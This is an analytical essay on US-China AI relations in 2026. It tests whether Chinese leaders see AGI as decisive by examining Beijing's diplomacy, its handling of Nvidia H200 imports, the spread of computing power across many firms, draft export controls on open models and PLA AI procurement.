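By late August the two governments were preparing to discuss AI before Xi's visit. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, set out Chinese terms. The United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" discussion. The post also called for a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The account's posts often signal official thinking, but they are not binding. China agreed to a dialogue less than four weeks later, so the demand for proof was probably a starting position for negotiation.

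According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September for preparatory talks and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. The two sides left chip controls, a long-standing grievance, out of the talks. At the summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

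The White House announced that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new term. China's foreign ministry may have been polite about the term, but the Chinese State Council's version of the agreement uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent described plans to share methods of testing models and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government issued the rule on overseas data centres.

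Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days after China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi spoke of managing differences, but the dispute over chips remained unsettled. Xi also called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

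The most concrete result was a promise about military AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker because it would allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets once a general had ordered the attack, which is roughly what some PLA theorists want. It still goes beyond the promise that Xi and Biden made in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

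Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Chinese and American governments now both describe their own AI as a safeguard and the other's as a weapon.

### Which complaints are really about AI

Chinese officials often make the same complaints about American limits on AI as they do about limits on other industries. In February 2023, when the White House told federal agencies to remove the video app TikTok from their devices, Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. The foreign ministry used the same phrase in September 2024, when Washington proposed to ban Chinese software from cars, and Guo and the commerce ministry used it about AI chips in November 2026. Nobody thinks Beijing expects a video app to decide the balance of power, so its use of the phrase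 is no evidence that it expects AI to do so.

The WTO complaint and Xi's charge of "all-round" containment also don't distinguish the weak claim from the strong one. They are good evidence that Beijing resents American power over its industries, and they fit the weak claim, but a leader who believed the strong claim might well have used the same words.

Chen's article passes the test because his warning depends on what particular models can do and would make no sense for cars or solar panels. The fears that Bloomberg reported also pass, though they carry less weight because the sources are anonymous. These statements support the middle claim, at least for hacking.

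They fall short of the strong claim. A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker once someone fixes it, and the same kind of model can help find and fix it. This kind of advantage could be frightening for a year, then mostly disappear once China had a similar model. Chen's complaint about foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems" implies that he wants more access and thinks it would help, which would be an odd priority if he thought the race was nearly lost.

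China accepted a dialogue that left out American chips. If Beijing had thought a shortage of those chips would soon make China permanently inferior, it should have put them at the top of the agenda and been reluctant to discuss anything else. This is only moderate evidence that Beijing did not think so, because it may have known that Trump would refuse, or may have expected to keep renting the chips abroad. The rule of November 2026 threatens that option, so China's response to it will be a better test than the summit was.

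Yuyuantantian's distinction between security threats and technological competition is the closest Chinese state media have come to sorting the grievances. Chip controls would presumably count as competition, and a model that can break into a power grid as a threat. Someone who held the strong claim would struggle to make this distinction, because they would see falling behind in the competition as the threat.

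## What spending, chip purchases and military contracts suggest

Chinese officials denounce American chip controls as containment, yet in 2025 and 2026 they turned away many American chips that Washington was willing to sell. Such actions can reveal views of AI that the officials' complaints don't, but interpreting them requires first working out what each claim about AI would lead a government to do.

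| | Weak claim: AI is a main source of power | Middle claim: better AI wins battles | Strong claim: the first to very advanced AI stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign chips** | Buy some, but protect Chinese chipmakers | Make sure the armed forces have enough | Buy every chip on offer |
| **Computing power** | Spread it among many firms and regions | Reserve some for military work | Pour it into one or two programmes |
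| **Best models** | Publish them to win users | Hold back those useful for war or hacking | Keep them secret |
| **Military contracts** | Few, and without hurry | Many, for sensors, command and weapons | Less urgent than the race itself |

In February 2026, Chan proposed tests for the first three rows. He argued that a government racing to AGI would have hurried to import Nvidia's H200 chips, taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and turned against open models. Beijing had done none of these. Later events have made all three results less clear.

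### The chips Beijing turned down

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington banned the H800. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said sales had to resume so that China would ship vital industrial materials again. Within weeks of that reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied building any. In August officials urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

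China gave up fairly little by refusing the H20. The chip has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, so it is useful for running models but poor for training them. The H200 was a harder choice, because it is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Seven months later hardly any of the chips had arrived. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, but each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The following week Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial'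 despite approvals*, 2026). Kessler doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Washington might never have approved that many, but China's own reported ceiling was a fifteenth of that number.

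Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei could not meet demand even in China. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and SemiAnalysis found that using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. As with the delay to Baidu's chatbot, officials apparently did not think a few months would decide the contest.

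Import figures overstate how far Beijing cut Chinese companies off from American chips, though. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Moonshot used foreign data centres to reach the vast majority of its Nvidia chips, which were vital in training Kimi K3. Chinese companies could therefore train on American chips abroad while Huawei kept most of the market at home. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing let in some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

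How much China loses by refusing foreign chips also depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese factories supply 100 units of computing power a year, and that their output grows by 50 per cent a year if the state keeps foreign chips out. If China instead imports 100 units every year, Huawei loses customers and domestic output grows by only 30 per cent a year. In the first year, China gets 230 units with imports and 150 without. In the third year it gets more without imports, 338 units against 320, and by the end of the fourth its total over all four years is also higher without them.

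With those numbers, a leader who expected the contest to end within two years should import chips, while one who expected it to end in the late 2030s should protect Huawei, even if he was certain that the winner would stay ahead for good. The handling of the H200 is therefore strong evidence that Chinese leaders do not believe AGI is both decisive and close, but it is little help in judging whether they believe it is decisive and distant.

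Beijing also had good reason to doubt that American supplies would last. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a halt to all sales to China, and two days later the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. Parekh adds that Moonshot had already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Officials who had insisted on Chinese chips could now cite these events in support of their position.

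### Computing power in many hands

China's nuclear weapons programme is its own example of a state-led race. In the 1950s and 1960s, Mao's government gave the programme priority access to scarce scientists and money, and the country, though very poor, tested an atomic bomb in 1964. Xi likes to cite that effort, but ChinaTalk noted in 2025 that he had not applied its methods to AGI.

He still doesn't seem to have done so. China is building a national computing network, but Chan cites Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, as explaining that it is a long-term project to make better use of scattered data centres. In September 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi) counted more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 companies. The largest technology company among the tenants leases about a fifth of national capacity, which is a lot for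 one firm but far less than a single programme would control.

*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. This is the nearest thing to a concentration of chips, but a large order from a private company isn't a sign of a race unless the state gives it priority over other customers.

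Huawei's own campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, currently holds an estimated 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to some 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The estimate comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much power the servers could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips the servers contained.

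That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, though two others may match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, ranging from the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range would be an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. By early 2028 Horinger should reach the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

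Blocked chip supply explains such a small figure better than a lack of interest in AI in Beijing. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and attributes much of its difficulty in catching up to American controls. Huawei is especially short of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI expects to remain its main problem until about 2028. Buildings and electricity are much less scarce. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China's data centres of all kinds have a capacity of over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That is more than two-fifths of America's capacity, yet China's leading AI site is only 7 per cent the size of America's largest, probably because China is short of chips.

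Supply doesn't explain everything, however. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or about 60 per cent of Colossus 2. China could not have matched the largest American site, whatever its leaders believed, but it could in principle have built a site more than eight times the size of Horinger by taking chips from all the other buyers. Instead, it let the chips go to many buyers. The difficulty of linking so many chips into one system may be part of the reason, but there is no sign that the state tried to do so.

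### Open models, with a licence attached

Chinese laboratories kept publishing strong models through the summer of 2026. On 27 July, Moonshot released the full Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) praised Chinese models for challenging the "closed" path of Western companies.

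Officials were less sure in private. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), they had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the weeks before the release to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Yet at the July conference in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts may be true, since a ministry can discuss a restriction before imposing it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted that Xi had called for both openness and security in the same speech, and concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance them.

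On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

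The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the rules would not cover technology that is already public (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Open releases would get automatic licences, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Yuyuantantian, the account linked to state television, said companies could keep selling "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

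Chan named a shift towards closed models as a sign of a race. The draft doesn't amount to such a shift, but it would let officials make one later by ceasing to issue licences automatically. The commerce ministry wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and the draft's outright bans cover military agents and sensitive data. These current concerns fit the middle claim. A government trying to guard a permanent lead would probably also restrict online access to its models, since rivals can train their own on the answers.

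Besides AI, the draft covered 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine, and the commerce ministry called the revision routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Being on the list therefore shows only that Beijing considers a technology valuable.

A country that is behind in AI also loses little by releasing its models openly. American laboratories have better models and learn little from Kimi K3, while Moonshot gains users all over the world. A Chinese company would lose much by publishing only if it had the best model. Until then, open release is rather poor evidence of what Beijing believes about AGI. A decision to stop open releases would also be poor evidence if the reason were fear of hackers.

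### What the PLA buys

Military contracts provide the best evidence on the middle claim. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024, or about 120 a month. At least 1,560 organisations won one, according to Daily Security Review's *China Is Blurring the Lines Between Civilian AI and Military Power*, so winners averaged fewer than two contracts each.

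Big state-owned arms companies and their research institutes still take most of the money, while younger firms win many of the smaller contracts for software, components and data services, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. Some younger firms also sell whole systems. Tengden's large TB-001 drone is among the first complete weapons systems that the PLA is known to have bought from a company the state doesn't own (Defense One, 2025).

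Universities also compete for this work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts for military AI in the two years, according to an article on the digital newsstand Magzter. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons at sea. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones quickly, and helping drone swarms sense changes in radio frequencies.

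Award notices record what the PLA bought. Requests for proposals, which ask companies to bid, record what it wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of requests from the same two years and found the PLA seeking AI for every domain of war, including software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and fuse data. This list closely matches the steps in the PLA's theory of intelligentized war, from sensing to fusion to command. Officers who only repeated the theory out of loyalty would have no need to order the equipment. (They might order some anyway, if their superiors expected it.)

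The notices leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most important work, and a count of AI contracts means little without a count of all the others. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that McFaul found the "sheer ambition" surprising. But a wide range of small projects could also mean that the army is experimenting because it doesn't yet know what works.

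The PLA was using Chinese language models by early 2025. Military hospitals used DeepSeek to suggest treatments, and the state arms maker Norinco advertised a self-driving support vehicle that ran on it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison measures speed and doesn't show whether the assessments were right. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private companies lead in selling such tools to the PLA and that military institutions are already running trials.

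Military researchers also want American chips. Reuters found in October 2025 that PLA tenders and patents still mentioned Nvidia chips that Washington had banned, and Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that laboratories with military ties were seeking them. Nvidia told Reuters that small numbers of old, second-hand chips posed no threat to American security. The number matters because a few chips are enough for targeting software but not for training a frontier model. This demand therefore fits the middle claim and has little to do with a race to AGI.

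### AI beside missiles, ships and warheads

China does not publish what it spends on military AI. Its announced defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (some $250 billion), but the Pentagon believes actual defence spending is much higher.

AI is clearly not crowding out China's nuclear weapons and warships, which are easier to count than software. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by mid-2024, and will pass 1,000 by 2030. China's navy had over 370 ships and submarines in 2024, more than any other navy, and the Pentagon expected it to have 435 by 2030. China commissioned its third aircraft carrier in November 2025.

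Lower spending on AI wouldn't show that the PLA values it less than these programmes. Software costs far less than a destroyer, so AI could receive a small share of the budget and still be what commanders value most. The programmes also depend on one another, because a long-range missile is useful only if some system can find its target. And if Chinese researchers are right to fear that American AI could find China's nuclear missiles, building more missiles is one sensible response. Part of the nuclear build-up may therefore reflect a belief that AI matters militarily, although China has several other reasons for it.

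The military parade in Beijing in September 2025 showed the same mixture. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* stresses the drones and autonomous aircraft on display. But China also displayed its land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time.

China's civilian plans are far larger than anything in the contract notices. According to Hart, the industry ministry's 2030 target for AI computing comes with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If that figure is right, China intends to spend over $100 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, equal to about two-fifths of its announced defence budget. The PLA could use some of this capacity, but most of it would serve offices, factories and phone users.

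### Which claims the conduct fits

Protecting Huawei, spreading chips among many companies and publishing models are policies the weak claim predicts. But a leader who held the middle claim might adopt them too, because a strong civilian industry also helps an army, so they don't show which claim China's leaders hold. The PLA's orders provide some evidence of this. Its requests for fusion and decision software suggest that some of the people who control procurement take the theory seriously, but the requests don't show that anyone expects AI to matter more than ships and missiles.

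The strong claim fits the evidence poorly if it includes an early date for AGI. Leaders who expected AGI to settle the contest by 2028 would have had to take the H200s, but China's leaders delayed for months. A secret programme is possible, but one the size of Colossus 2 would need more chips than Huawei had sold by March 2026, as well as buildings and cooling towers that satellites can photograph.

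Most of what Chinese leaders have done, including protecting Huawei, still makes sense if they expect the decisive moment to come much later. Now that Nvidia has stopped selling to China and Washington is closing the route through foreign data centres, Beijing has fewer chips to allocate. If DeepSeek gets its 160,000 chips while Alibaba and Tencent go without, it will be considerably more plausible that the leaders expect a decisive moment in the more distant future.
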